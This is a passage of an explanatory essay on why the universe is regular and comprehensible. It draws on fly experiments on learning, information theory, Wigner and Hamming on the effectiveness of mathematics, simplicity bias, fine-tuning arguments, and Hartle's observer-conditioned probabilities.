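At first, the bitter taste had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the experimental flies clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23 their learning gave them a 15% fitness advantage over the controls. Later tests, within the 51 generations they reported, showed that the flies had evolved both faster learning and better memory. A single 45-minute session with quinine changed their preference, whereas the controls needed three or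 five sessions. After five sessions, the effect lasted at least three hours in the experimental flies but vanished within two in the controls. The improvement also carried over to apple and tomato, which had not been used in the selection.

The flies also showed the loss in fitness that *c* represents. Larvae from the experimental populations competed less well than control larvae, whether or not they ever had to learn anything as adults. Flies that had to learn something every day laid fewer eggs.

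Better learning can evolve even when the right choice never changes. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) rewarded flies for choosing the same fruit in every generation for 47 generations. In some populations, quinine made the other fruit bitter for the first three hours. The other populations had no quinine and so no cue to learn from. The flies with the cue evolved better learning.

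The example with *p* = 1 rules this out only if an animal without the cue already makes the best choice. These flies did not. In the populations selected to learn to prefer pineapple, flies that had received no quinine still laid about 43% of their eggs on orange. So *p* should measure how often the animal's inherited habit is right, and the best possible habit may be right much more often. Learning can be worthwhile in a constant world as long as the inherited habit is imperfect, and Mery and Kawecki suspected that these flies' habit might always be imperfect.

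In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Aimee Dunlap and Stephens (2009) varied both the reliability of the cue and the constancy of the right choice. Dunlap's dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), which includes this work, reports that the experiment ran for 30 generations and that the combination of the two variables determined where learning evolved. One would expect this pattern if *q* and *p* matter only in relation to each other.

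In a second experiment, lasting 40 generations, the researchers varied the reliability of odours and colours separately. The flies evolved to learn better about whichever of the two was reliable than about the other. Dunlap and Stephens published this result in 2014 as evidence about "prepared learning", the tendency of animals to learn some things more easily than others. UMSL (2014), the news service of Dunlap's university, gave the example of monkeys that learn to fear snakes but not flowers. The flies had in effect inherited a bias towards the kind of evidence that had been reliable for their ancestors.

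The evidence is still thin. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) reports a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial, but also that direct tests have proved difficult. Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved fly populations when it shut down during the pandemic, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, so they can't be studied again. Selection for learning can also fail. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* (2025) describes an attempt to breed flies that would learn better about odours in a Y-shaped maze. The selection changed how the flies climbed, but not how well they learned or remembered.

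### Hartle's laboratory test

The fly experiments partly provide the laboratory test Hartle hoped for, since they vary regularity. But he wanted to see whether simple information-gathering subsystems would evolve, and a fly is already an information-gathering subsystem.

A newer experiment isolates regularity more cleanly, although it did not measure learning. Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, kept flies for 11 generations under one of three temperature regimes: a steady 27 °C, a daily cycle between 21 °C and 33 °C in eight steps, or the same eight steps in an order that was shuffled every week. The last two regimes had the same average and extremes, and differed only in predictability. Before testing the flies, the researchers raised all three groups at 27 °C for two generations to remove effects of the parents'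 environment. Flies from the predictable cycle had evolved better survival, while those from the shuffled regime had evolved lower fecundity, so predictability affected evolution. The shuffled regime still had a lot of regularity, since each order repeated every day for a week and a generation lasted only two weeks.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) evolved short computer programs in a virtual world called Avida, starting from an ancestor that could only reproduce. Random mutations added instructions for sensing, moving and turning. The better a program followed a winding trail of nutrients, the faster its offspring could reproduce. Nutrients along the trail carried numbers that indicated its direction, but these helped only programs that had acquired a way to use them.

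Programs evolved reflexes for patterns that stayed the same across generations. Learning evolved where patterns varied between generations but held steady for part of a program's life, as Stephens's model would predict. Even then, it was rare, often because a lineage had found another flexible strategy that worked nearly as well. Learning also needed some patterns that lasted across generations, because it evolved out of reflexes, which could evolve only where such patterns existed.

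Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Hartle's proposal. But the researchers supplied the ancestor's ability to reproduce, and the computer executed each instruction the same way every time, so most of the regularity that the programs depended on never varied. The same is true of the flies, whose chemistry worked as usual throughout and who could not have lived otherwise. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which regularities make learning worthwhile, but they hardly test Hartle's claim that such subsystems need some regularity to exist at all.

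### What a bit of information is worth

In the foraging example, payoffs add up from day to day, but population growth multiplies, which changes the value of information. Suppose a microbe has a dry-season form and a wet-season form, and each season is dry with probability 0.6. Microbes in the right form double in number and those in the wrong form die. A population with only the dry-season form would die out in the first wet season. Without a cue, the best policy is to hedge, putting 60% of each generation into the dry-season form and 40% into the other. The population then multiplies by 1.2 in a dry season and 0.8 in a wet one, which comes to about 2% growth per generation in the long run.

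Now give the microbes a free cue that is right 90% of the time, and let them adjust the proportions accordingly. The long-run growth rate, in doublings per generation, is

$$G = 1 - H(X) + I(X;Y)$$

Here the uncertainty about the season $X$ is $H(X) = 0.97$ bits. The cue $Y$ reduces this uncertainty by an average of 0.51 bits, which is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$. Using the cue raises growth from 2% to about 46% per generation. Each bit of information per generation adds one doubling.

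*The fitness value of information* (2010), by Matina Donaldson-Matasci, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann, relates this result to less extreme cases. The gain in growth rate from a cue cannot exceed the mutual information between the cue and the environment, and sometimes equals it. Biologists can therefore calculate an upper limit on the value of a signal before they know what it means or how an organism uses it. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) extends the approach to cases where the value does not exactly equal the mutual information but still does not depend on how fast each form multiplies in each environment.

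Even a very weak regularity can be useful to a population. If the cue is right only 55% of the time, the foraging animal should ignore it even if it takes no effort to get, because when the scent points to the sun the food is still more likely to be in the shade. But the microbes can shift their proportions slightly and grow about half a per cent faster per generation. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) finds that, in a model of individuals reproducing in a fluctuating environment, the marginal value of information is infinite when the population has none and falls as it acquires more. This makes it less surprising that *E. coli* manages with about a hundredth of a bit per second.

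A population can also do without a cue. Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler showed in 2005 that switching between forms at random can beat sensing if the environment changes rarely, because the machinery for sensing uses resources all the time. *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* (Maloney, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies the related possibility that animals' preferences shift at random during their lives because the shifts help in an unpredictable environment. Such strategies are consistent with Hartle's argument, because even the microbes that hedged 60:40 were exploiting the regularity that about 60% of seasons are dry. If the proportion of dry seasons wandered without limit, no fixed hedge would be safe.

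*The Physics of Life* (2025) suggests studying the fitness value of information in chemostats, vessels in which researchers can control cells' environment and measure their growth. That would be close to the bacterial experiments Hartle had in mind.

### The cost of useless memories

Storing information has a physical cost as well, which depends on whether the information predicts anything. Still and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, analysed a physical system driven by a changing signal. The system's state contains some information about the signal's present value, $I_{\text{mem}}$, and some about its next value, $I_{\text{pred}}$. The difference is memory that is no help in predicting, which they call "useless nostalgia". They proved that it is proportional to the average work wasted as the signal changes. More may be wasted at other stages, so *On the thermodynamics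 of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) gives the result as a lower bound:

$$I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}} \;\le\; \beta\,\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle$$

Here $\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle$ is the average wasted work, and β is 1 divided by the product of the temperature and Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, each useless bit wastes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Consider a system that stores the latest digit of a signal. If the signal alternates between 0 and 1, the stored bit determines the next digit, so the theorem doesn't require any waste. If the signal is a series of coin tosses, the stored bit is useless for prediction. If each digit repeats the previous one 90% of the time, about 0.53 bits are predictive and 0.47 are useless.

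The minimum energy required is only a few per cent of what a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. The disadvantages that Mery measured in flies matter far more to evolution. The theorem is interesting because better engineering cannot get below this minimum. In a patternless world, everything such a system remembered about its surroundings would be waste.

Hartle's subsystems also act on their surroundings, so they may need to remember their past actions to predict what they will observe next. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) proves that in some environments, any agent that extracts work as efficiently as possible must forget some of its past actions, and so cannot also predict as well as possible. Energy efficiency therefore favours prediction in the simpler setting where the agent does not act, but can conflict with it when the agent does.

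### Order that looks like noise

A world may contain a great deal of order that an agent never detects. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Synchronizing to the Environment*, worked out how such a world would look from inside. Their agent watches a stream of symbols and counts how often each block of *L* symbols occurs. The uncertainty about a block is $H(L)$ bits. As the blocks get longer, the uncertainty per symbol approaches a limit *h*, which is the true randomness of the source. The "excess entropy" *E* is the amount of information that the past contains about the future. If the agent estimates the randomness by dividing $H(L)$ by *L*, then once the blocks are long enough to capture the pattern, its estimate is too high by

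$$\frac{H(L)}{L} - h = \frac{E}{L}$$

The alternating string 010101… has no true randomness, so *h* = 0. Its excess entropy is one bit, because knowing whether the next digit is 0 or 1 determines every digit after it. An agent that counts single digits finds equal numbers of 0s and 1s and concludes that each digit carries one bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss. Counting pairs reduces the estimate to half a bit per digit, and counting blocks of ten reduces it to a tenth of a bit. Crutchfield and Feldman describe these overestimates as regularity converted into apparent randomness.

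Looking at longer blocks helps, but the data required grows very quickly with their length. There are more than a billion possible blocks of thirty binary digits, and the source may change before the agent has seen enough of them. An agent can also make the opposite mistake of assuming the source has more memory than it does, and it will then think the world more predictable than it is. For example, an agent that wrongly attributes one bit of memory to a series of ten coin tosses will calculate 0.9 bits of randomness per toss instead of 1.

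An agent that sees disorder cannot conclude that its world is disordered, because the world may contain patterns that are too long for it to remember or too slow for it to notice in its lifetime. The existence of a simple agent puts a lower limit on how regular its surroundings are, but no upper limit.

### Beyond the cage

In Mery and Kawecki's first experiment, the flies learned a regularity that lasted nine hours and filled a cage 19 centimetres long. They also relied on other conditions, such as the air, the temperature and the chemistry of their food, but these too had to hold only where and when the flies lived. The probabilities in the foraging example and the mutual information in the theory of growth also describe an organism's own surroundings. These studies support the view that learning requires local regularity, and show that the learnable part of it can be weak, brief and confined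 to a small space.

A regularity that has held for many generations is not guaranteed to last. By generation 27, bitterness had long been a good guide to where the experimental flies should lay their eggs. Then insecticide accidentally poisoned flies in the laboratory, and the researchers suspended the selection for five generations. Bitterness stopped being a good guide for a reason that no fly could have learned about. When selection resumed, the difference between experimental and control flies was smaller in some generations than it had been before.

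The studies also provide no evidence about global regularity, because natural selection cannot favour an animal for being right about a place that never affects it or its descendants. The success of Newton's theory of gravitation far beyond any animal's habitat therefore needs a different explanation.

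## Why is the world more comprehensible than survival requires?

A frog can survive by relying on rough regularities in how things move near its pond, and Hartle's argument guarantees only as much order as such creatures need. Yet people have found laws that hold inside atoms and in distant galaxies.

The physicist Eugene Wigner, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), pointed out that physical laws can be far more accurate than the evidence that first suggested them. Isaac Newton connected the fall of a rock with the motion of the Moon, but could check his law of gravitation to an accuracy of only about 4%. The law later proved accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a per cent, at least a 40,000-fold improvement.

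Wigner's example from quantum mechanics is stranger. Werner Heisenberg's original rules of calculation applied only to systems whose classical motion repeats in a certain way. Max Born, Pascual Jordan and Heisenberg rewrote the rules in terms of matrices, grids of numbers that mathematicians had studied long before. The new theory worked for hydrogen, which was no great surprise, because the older theory of hydrogen had helped inspire the rules. But it also worked for helium, where the original rules are meaningless because the two electrons do not move in the required way. The calculated value of helium's lowest energy agrees with experiment to one part in ten million.

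The mathematics used in physics often came from people who were not thinking about physics. Nothing in ordinary experience suggests complex numbers, and mathematicians valued them for the beautiful theorems they made possible, but quantum mechanics can hardly do without them. Wigner called the fit between mathematics and physics "a wonderful gift which we neither understand nor deserve".

Wigner thought that all the laws of nature together account for only a small part of what we know about the inanimate world. Newton's laws, for example, predict where a planet will go, given its position and velocity, but they do not explain why there is a planet there. The puzzle is why the laws that cover this small part are so simple and accurate.

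### Hamming's four explanations

The mathematician Richard Hamming had met the puzzle at work. During the Second World War he helped with calculations for the atomic bomb, which nobody could check with a small-scale experiment, and the results agreed well with the first test explosion. Hamming (1980), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, offered four partial explanations:

- People see what they look for. Hamming borrowed a parable from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which men fish with a net, examine their catch and conclude that the sea contains no fish below a certain size.
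- People choose mathematics to suit the problem. When single numbers turned out to be inadequate for describing forces, they invented vectors.
- Science answers few questions. It has contributed nothing, in Hamming's view, to questions about truth, beauty and justice.
- Evolution favoured creatures with better models of the world.

Hamming doubted that evolution explains much, because natural selection has had too little time to produce a talent for science. There have been at most 20 human generations since Galileo and Newton, and at most 200 in the past 4,000 years. He did not refute the other three explanations, but concluded that all four together were not enough. In *Why Reality Has A Well-Known Math Bias* (2025), the blogger Linch replies briefly to those three. A habit of seeing what we look for would not make satellite navigation work. Mathematicians developed some of the mathematics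 for its beauty, before physicists needed it. Science also answers some questions spectacularly well, even if it answers few.

People probably do notice mainly the parts of the world they can understand, as in Eddington's analogy of the net. Physicists look for phenomena that depend on only a few conditions, and Wigner observed that their most impressive predictions concern machines, such as radars, which they build so that they know all the relevant conditions. He also reported that a student had asked whether a theory that concentrated on the phenomena physicists now disregard could explain just as much while having little in common with present physics. Wigner admitted there was no definite evidence against this.

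So the known laws are a biased sample, and the world as a whole may be much less comprehensible than physics suggests. But the bias does not explain why Newton's law fit better as measurements improved. Suppose that physicists had adopted a false law because it matched one measurement to within 4%, and that the true value was equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. The chance that the law would be right to within a ten-thousandth of a per cent is 1 in 40,000, or 1 in 1.6 billion for two unrelated measurements. Physicists have certainly tried and forgotten many elegant ideas that failed, but too few to make a long run of such successes likely.

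### Minds that have to pay for themselves

Linch's own explanation starts with the brain's energy use, which in humans is about 20% of the body's total. A lineage will develop a brain that needs so much energy only if each small improvement on the way brings some benefit. Bacteria follow chemical gradients, bees learn where flowers are, and crows drop nuts on roads for cars to crack. A crow that has learned this can go on to learn that the cars stop at red lights, which makes it safer to collect the nuts. Such steps are possible because the patterns build on one another.

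Linch contrasts this with the life of a shrimp at the bottom of a turbulent waterfall. If everything that mattered behaved like that water, a little skill at spotting patterns might help in a calm pocket, but more skill would not help further. Linch concludes that minds capable of mathematics arise mostly in worlds where simple patterns lead to deeper ones. This is a selection effect, a bias in what observers see that arises because only some situations contain observers. Similarly, someone waiting on hold for customer support has probably called at a busy time, because that is when most callers are waiting.

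Linch's argument avoids Hamming's objection about generations because it doesn't require natural selection to have adapted human minds to physics. It requires only that such minds be rare in worlds without deep patterns. The Avida experiments, in which learning evolved from reflexes, give some support to the idea that evolution needs an easy first step.

Linch calls a world "simple" if creatures in a small region can find regularities that keep holding as they explore further, from valleys to planets to galaxies. This is not necessarily the same as having a short description length, since the inhabitants of a world with a short description might never discover the pattern. Simplicity in this sense is close to global regularity, so Linch's argument would fill the gap in Hartle's if it worked.

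Linch's main worry concerns numbers. Suppose that a mathematically simple world is 10²⁰ times as likely as a complex one to produce mathematical minds, but that there are 10³⁰ complex worlds for every simple one. Then the minds in complex worlds outnumber those in simple worlds by

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{20}} = 10^{10}$$

or ten billion to one, and a mathematician should expect to live in a complex world. Nobody knows either number. Another commenter on Linch's essay, Knight Lee, suspected that the selection effect may not be needed at all, because worlds that have life but no patterns for intelligence to exploit may not be especially common.

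### Purple bananas

Donald Hobson made a more damaging objection in a comment on Linch's essay. Hobson agreed that intelligence cannot evolve in total chaos. It requires patterns that an unusually clever caveman can spot and others miss, such as how stones chip into axes or how other members of the tribe behave. But no caveman benefits from understanding what happens near the speed of light. Two worlds could therefore be alike at everyday speeds but differ near the speed of light. In one, fast-moving things obey the compact mathematics of relativity. In the other, moving that fast makes apples ripen faster, oranges ripen slower and bananas turn purple, with no deeper pattern. Intelligence is equally likely to evolve in both, so its existence gives us no reason to think we live in the first.

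Hobson's other examples are worlds whose rules are arbitrary but worth learning. Most fantasy stories with a magic system describe such a world, and so did many people's beliefs before modern science. The computer game Minecraft would be another if its source code were the fundamental physics. That code is much more ad hoc than real physics, but a clever inhabitant would still do better than a stupid one. A comment that Linch reprints under the essay describes a more extreme case, a world where no rule holds at all times and places but engineers gradually collect enough techniques to build a civilisation like ours.

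Linch replied in one line that Hobson was assuming the filters come much later than Linch thinks. If this means that selection happened among simpler organisms, the difficulty gets worse, because worms and bacteria depend on fewer regularities than cavemen do. A more generous reading is that life needs stars and atoms, which involve high speeds and energies, so physics far from everyday conditions has to be suitable too. But that physics could be reliable enough for stars without being elegant, just as Minecraft's rules work the same way every time without being elegant.

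Linch could also answer that the world of purple bananas takes longer to describe, since its laws include a list of exceptions, and that we should consider such worlds less probable from the start. That is reasonable, but then this prior assumption explains why physics is elegant, and the evolution of minds adds nothing to the explanation.

Linch's essay suggests a test by asking whether the physics of very large and very small things should be less simple because evolution depended on it less. If selection were the source of the elegance, it should fade away from the human scale, but it doesn't obviously do so. People find atoms hard to imagine, as Hamming noted, but the equations for helium are compact and extremely accurate. Linch's argument therefore plausibly explains why everyday patterns build on one another, but it does not explain Wigner's examples.

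### When small details cancel out

Some explanations do not rely on observer selection. The most secure starts from coarse-graining, which works where large-scale behaviour depends little on small-scale detail. Li points to renormalisation, a method in which physicists repeatedly redescribe a system at a larger scale and find that only a few variables still matter.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take a long list of independent random numbers, all drawn from the same distribution, with an average of zero and a finite spread. Replace each pair by a single number,

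$$x' = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and then repeat the procedure on the new list. Dividing by √2 keeps the spread the same, but each round also divides the lopsidedness of the distribution (its skewness) by √2. After ten rounds, each number combines 1,024 of the originals, and only 1/32 of the lopsidedness remains. The distribution approaches the same bell curve whatever it looked like at the start, and only the spread survives.

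This explains one of Wigner's examples of an unexpected connection. A statistician shows a friend a paper on population trends, and the friend refuses to believe that π, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, has anything to do with populations. But π is in the formula for the bell curve, which appears wherever many small independent influences add up.

Because small details often cancel out, people can understand the world one layer at a time. The cancelling also helps explain how a strictly false theory can still work extremely well. Einstein's theory of relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but for a planet moving at the Earth's speed the corrections are only about one part in a hundred million. Newton's mechanics could therefore pass much stricter tests than any he could carry out.

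This doesn't explain why the deeper theory is also simple. It even strengthens Hobson's objection, because if life at our scale depends on few small-scale details, it could have evolved under many kinds of small-scale physics, including complicated ones.

### Monkeys typing programs

A second explanation is that many processes produce simple results more often than one would expect. The universal distribution is the purest case. In *‘Simplicity bias’ in science*, the physicist Ard Louis pictures it as a monkey typing computer programs at random. The shorter the program for a sequence, the more likely the monkey is to produce that sequence.

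The distribution applies strictly to general-purpose computers, but Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for ordinary processes that turn inputs into outputs. If the inputs are random, the probability of an output *x* has an approximate upper limit:

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(x)$ estimates the output's description length, using a method similar to file compression. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the process. The formula sets no lower limit, so a simple output can also be rare.

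In one test, Dingle and colleagues studied RNA, a molecule whose strands fold according to the order of their chemical letters. There are about 10³³ possible strands of 55 letters, and they can fold into about 10¹³ patterns. Fewer than one in a thousand of these patterns account for half of all the strands, and the common patterns are simple. With their estimate of *a*, ten extra bits of complexity lower a pattern's maximum probability by a factor of about nine. They found similar biases in models of the body's daily rhythm and financial trading, and in a set of rules for drawing plants. According to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, researchers have since observed simplicity bias in other systems, including protein structures and artificial neural networks.

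If physical processes behave like this, scientists should often meet simple patterns that no one designed or selected. But this depends on the process being simple. Dingle and colleagues showed this with a process defined by a 32 by 32 grid of random numbers. It also produced a few outputs far more often than the rest, but these were no simpler than the others. When they built the grid by repeating one simple row, shifted one place each time, the bias towards simplicity returned. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) explains that an arbitrarily complex process could give any output any probability.

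Simplicity bias therefore helps to explain why a world with simple laws contains so many simple things, but not why the laws are simple. Perhaps a simple process generated the laws too, which would make a law with a list of exceptions unlikely, but this is speculation because nobody knows of such a process. Even if one exists, its results might usually be complex. Dingle and colleagues point out the same counting problem that worried Linch. Each simple output can be far more probable than each complex one, but there may be so many complex outputs that a complex result is still more likely overall.

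### Walker's network of possible worlds

In *The Descent of Math*, the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker (2016) looks for a physical cause that would explain both why the world is comprehensible and why it contains beings that comprehend it. Like Hobson, she thinks observer selection cannot explain this. If the constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism were 4% different, stars could not make carbon and we would not exist, but our existence does not depend in the same way on our ability to do mathematics.

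Walker pictures all possible states of the universe as a network, with an arrow from one state to another if the first can cause the second. Some of these arrows, she argues, depend on knowledge. The Moon and the International Space Station both orbit the Earth as Newton's laws predict, but an explanation of how the station got there has to include people who knew those laws. People could also launch a second station within months, whereas the Earth cannot easily acquire a second Moon. A state that contains knowledge therefore leads to many more states, and more reliably. Walker assumes that the universe moves through this network at random, and infers that it will spend most of its time in well-connected states, which are the ones that contain comprehenders.

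The weak point in this inference is that Walker measures knowledge by the number of arrows leading out of a state, but how often a random walk visits a state depends on the arrows leading in. In the same way, a room with twenty exits and one hidden entrance will usually be empty. Her partial answer is that knowledge tends to be passed on, for example when organisms reproduce, so a universe that reaches a state with knowledge will tend to stay among such states. Whether it does depends on how easily the knowledge is lost, which Walker does not estimate.

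The proposal also assumes that there is something to know. Walker says that the states must be comprehensible, because otherwise knowledge would not connect them. So she may have a reason to expect comprehenders in a world with discoverable laws, but she has not explained why our world has such laws. She described the framework as still under development.

### Is the universe fine-tuned for discovery?

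In *The Argument from Physical Constants*, the philosopher Robin Collins (2018) argues that someone intended the world to be comprehensible. Many philosophers and physicists have discussed whether the constants of physics are fine-tuned for life, meaning that life is possible only if they lie within very narrow ranges. A common explanation is that there may be many universes with different constants, and observers find themselves only in those that permit life. Collins proposes that the constants also lie in a small range that is especially good for science. He argues that the common explanation does not account for this, because observers could exist in a universe where science was harder. Hobson's objection to Linch relies on the same point.

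The blog post *The Fine-Tuning for Discoverability* (2014) quotes some of Collins's examples. If electromagnetism were slightly stronger, open wood fires would go out, and people might never have learned to work metal. If it were weaker, light microscopes would show less detail while cells stayed the same size. Collins also used the idea to answer the physicist Sean Carroll, who had argued that the early universe had much lower entropy than life requires, which is odd if a designer adjusted it for life. Collins replied that the low entropy is useful for discovery. It lets us see other galaxies, and it spread matter evenly enough for physicists to apply general relativity to the whole universe.

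To get from such examples to a designer, Collins (2008), in *The Case for Cosmic Design*, uses the likelihood principle. Evidence *E* supports one hypothesis over another to the degree that it is more probable under the first:

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{design})}{P(E \mid \text{no design})}$$

Collins judges that an intelligible universe would be very surprising if nobody had designed it, but not if God had. He acknowledges that these probabilities express what a reasonable person would expect, rather than measured frequencies.

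The numerator is hard to estimate. Paul Draper (2008) complains in *Collins' Case for Cosmic Design* that Collins sometimes seems to argue for an all-powerful and morally perfect God, and at other times for an unspecified intelligent designer. The difference matters because a designer with unknown aims might not care whether anyone discovers the laws of physics. The denominator is no easier to estimate. If simple laws are fairly probable without a designer, for any reason, then we should expect some discoverability without one too.

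The examples also assume that everything else would stay the same. A reader of the 2014 blog post pointed out that wood might still burn on a planet whose atmosphere was more than half oxygen, and that living things might have larger cells where microscopes were weaker. The reader's objection was that Collins had assumed these combinations were physically impossible, though the reader did not claim that they are possible.

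The problem illustrated by Eddington's net also arises here. People who made their discoveries with fire, microscopes and visible galaxies will notice how convenient these are, but will find it harder to list the discoveries that different physical constants would have made easy. A fair test of fine-tuning would also count the obstacles to discovery. For example, it is usually estimated that probing quantum gravity directly would take particles with about a million billion times the energy that the largest accelerator can reach.

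## What follows about the universe from the fact that someone is there to ask?

Linch treated the existence of mathematicians as evidence about the laws of physics. Such arguments are easy to get wrong because nobody can observe a universe without observers. Hartle and his collaborators worked out rules for handling these arguments.

A theory of the universe gives probabilities for what happens. To test the theory, people need probabilities for what they will see, and Hartle points out that these are different things. His example is the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the hot early universe. It cools as space expands, from about 3,000 degrees above absolute zero when atoms formed to less than 3 degrees now. "What temperature will we observe?" has no answer until we add when we are looking. Hartle therefore conditions on data *D* that describe the observers and their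 situation, including the time since the Big Bang:

$$P(\text{we observe } O) = P(O \mid D)$$

Humans are so small that leaving them out of the calculation would hardly change the probabilities for the large-scale history of the universe, but it can greatly change the probabilities for what they see.

### Likely to happen, likely to be seen

Hartle and Hertog (2015), in *The Observer Strikes Back*, call the two kinds of probability "third-person" and "first-person", and show with a simple model that they can favour different universes. A universe is a row of boxes, each as large as the region we can see. Every box has the same tiny chance $p_E$ of containing observers. If a universe of type *k* has $N_k$ boxes and occurs with probability $p_k$, the first-person probability of finding ourselves in it is

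$$P(\text{we see } k) \propto p_k\left[1-(1-p_E)^{N_k}\right]$$

The bracket is the chance that the universe contains at least one observer.

Suppose a small universe of 10 boxes occurs with probability 0.9, a large one of 1,000 boxes occurs with probability 0.1, and each box has a one-in-a-million chance, $p_E$, of containing an observer. The small universe then has about one chance in 100,000 of containing anyone, and the large one about one in 1,000. The small universe is nine times as likely to occur, but anyone who exists has a 92% chance of living in the large one. This effect disappears if both universes are big enough that they almost certainly contain observers. With a billion times as many boxes in each, the odds return to nine to one in favour of the smaller.

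Hartle and Hertog apply this to inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the very early universe. In one of their models, the histories most likely to occur have very little inflation. But to match our observations, the universe must have grown by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) at least about 60 times, which multiplies its volume by about 10⁷⁸. Since larger universes have more places for observers, the first-person probabilities shift strongly towards histories with a lot of inflation.

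Differences in physics can also make observers more likely in some universes than in others. If the cosmological constant, which speeds up the expansion of space, were much larger than it is, galaxies could not have formed by now. The first-person probability of seeing such a value is therefore close to zero, however likely the value is to occur. Hartle and Hertog stress that this selection needs no special principle, because it follows from conditioning on the observers. Hartle's argument about comprehensibility applies the same reasoning to lawless worlds instead of worlds without galaxies.

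### Three possible worlds

An example with invented numbers shows how much this kind of selection can establish. Suppose the world is either lawful everywhere, lawful only in our region of it, or lawless. Suppose also that observers are certain to exist in the first two cases and cannot exist in the third.

| World | Prior | Chance of observers | Given observers | Chance of order outside the patch | Given order outside too |
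|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful everywhere | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Lawful only in our patch | 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Lawless | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Conditioning on observers rules out the lawless world, which had been the most probable. The other two worlds share its probability in proportion to their priors, so the probability of lawfulness everywhere rises from 0.1 to 0.25. But the odds of lawfulness everywhere against only local lawfulness stay at one to three, because both worlds were certain to contain observers. On these numbers, an agent that knows only that it exists should still think the order around it is probably local.

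Evidence from outside the patch changes this. Suppose astronomers find that hydrogen in distant galaxies absorbs the same colours of light as hydrogen in a laboratory. Suppose also that this match is certain if the laws hold everywhere, but has a one-in-a-hundred chance if they hold only here. The weights become 0.25 × 1 and 0.75 × 0.01, so the observation raises the probability that the laws hold everywhere from 0.25 to about 0.97.

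Unlike order seen through a telescope, order in an observer's own patch is not evidence that laws are universal. Once we have conditioned on observers, such order is certain whether the world has universal laws or is patchy, so seeing it should not change the odds. Suppose that only one place in a hundred in a patchy world has stones that fall reliably. Concluding that reliable stones here favour universal laws by a hundred to one would count the same fact twice, because the observer could not have been standing in one of the other 99 places.

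The existence of observers doesn't imply more order than they need. No frog depends on the extreme accuracy of Newton's law of gravitation, so discovering that accuracy was new evidence for exact laws over rough ones.

The lawful patch could also be limited in time rather than space. If "lawful forever" has a prior of 0.1, "lawful until tomorrow" 0.3 and "lawless" 0.6, conditioning on observers rules out "lawless" and again leaves the other two at 0.25 and 0.75. This time a telescope can't help us choose between them, because everything anyone has ever seen is equally likely under both. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, notes that for every model one can construct another that agrees with it about the past and departs from it from some later date. His example was 2020, which passed without incident, but the same argument works for 2050.

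The chance that the laws fail tomorrow depends on how the prior spreads its 0.3 over possible dates. If all of it falls on tomorrow, the agent should be 75% sure that the laws will fail then. Suppose instead that it is spread evenly over 1,000 days, of which 900 have passed. The agent's existence today rules out those 900 dates. The remaining dates share a weight of 0.03, against 0.1 for "lawful forever", so the chance of failure tomorrow is only about 0.2%. The existence of observers doesn't favour one spread over the other.

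### What if patchy worlds rarely contain anyone?

The example assumed that a patchy world was certain to contain observers. Suppose each patch has one chance in a million of being orderly enough for them, and the world has 1,000 patches. The patchy world then has about one chance in 1,000 of containing any observers. If the lawful world is still certain to contain them, the weights are 0.1 for the lawful world and 0.0003 for the patchy one, and the existence of observers alone raises the probability of universal laws to 99.7%. With ten billion patches, however, the patchy world is again almost certain to have observers somewhere, and the probability of universal laws drops back to 25%.

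So an observer's existence can be evidence that the world is regular everywhere, but only if less regular worlds would be both hostile to observers and small. Nobody knows how large a world with only patches of regularity would be. Linch raises a similar worry, that complex worlds might be numerous enough to make up for their poor chances of producing mathematicians.

These calculations take into account whether a world contains any observers, but not how many. Philosophers disagree about whether the number matters. Under the self-sampling assumption, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist in some "reference class". Under the self-indication assumption, they should also assign a higher probability to worlds with more observers who, for all they know, could be them.

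Suppose the lawful world contains 1,000 civilisations and the patchy world 10, all of them like ours. Self-sampling leaves the probability of universal laws at 0.25, because a random civilisation in either world would find what we find. Self-indication multiplies each world's prior by its number of civilisations, which gives weights in the ratio 100 to 3 and raises the probability to 0.97. If the patchy world had a million civilisations instead, self-indication would lower the probability to about 0.0003.

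Self-indication therefore leads to near-certainty about questions that seem to require astronomical observations. If two theories of the cosmos are equally well supported, but one predicts a trillion times as many people like us, someone who follows the rule should be almost certain that this theory is the true one before anyone does an experiment. If one theory predicts infinitely many such people, the rule favours it without limit over any theory that predicts a finite number.

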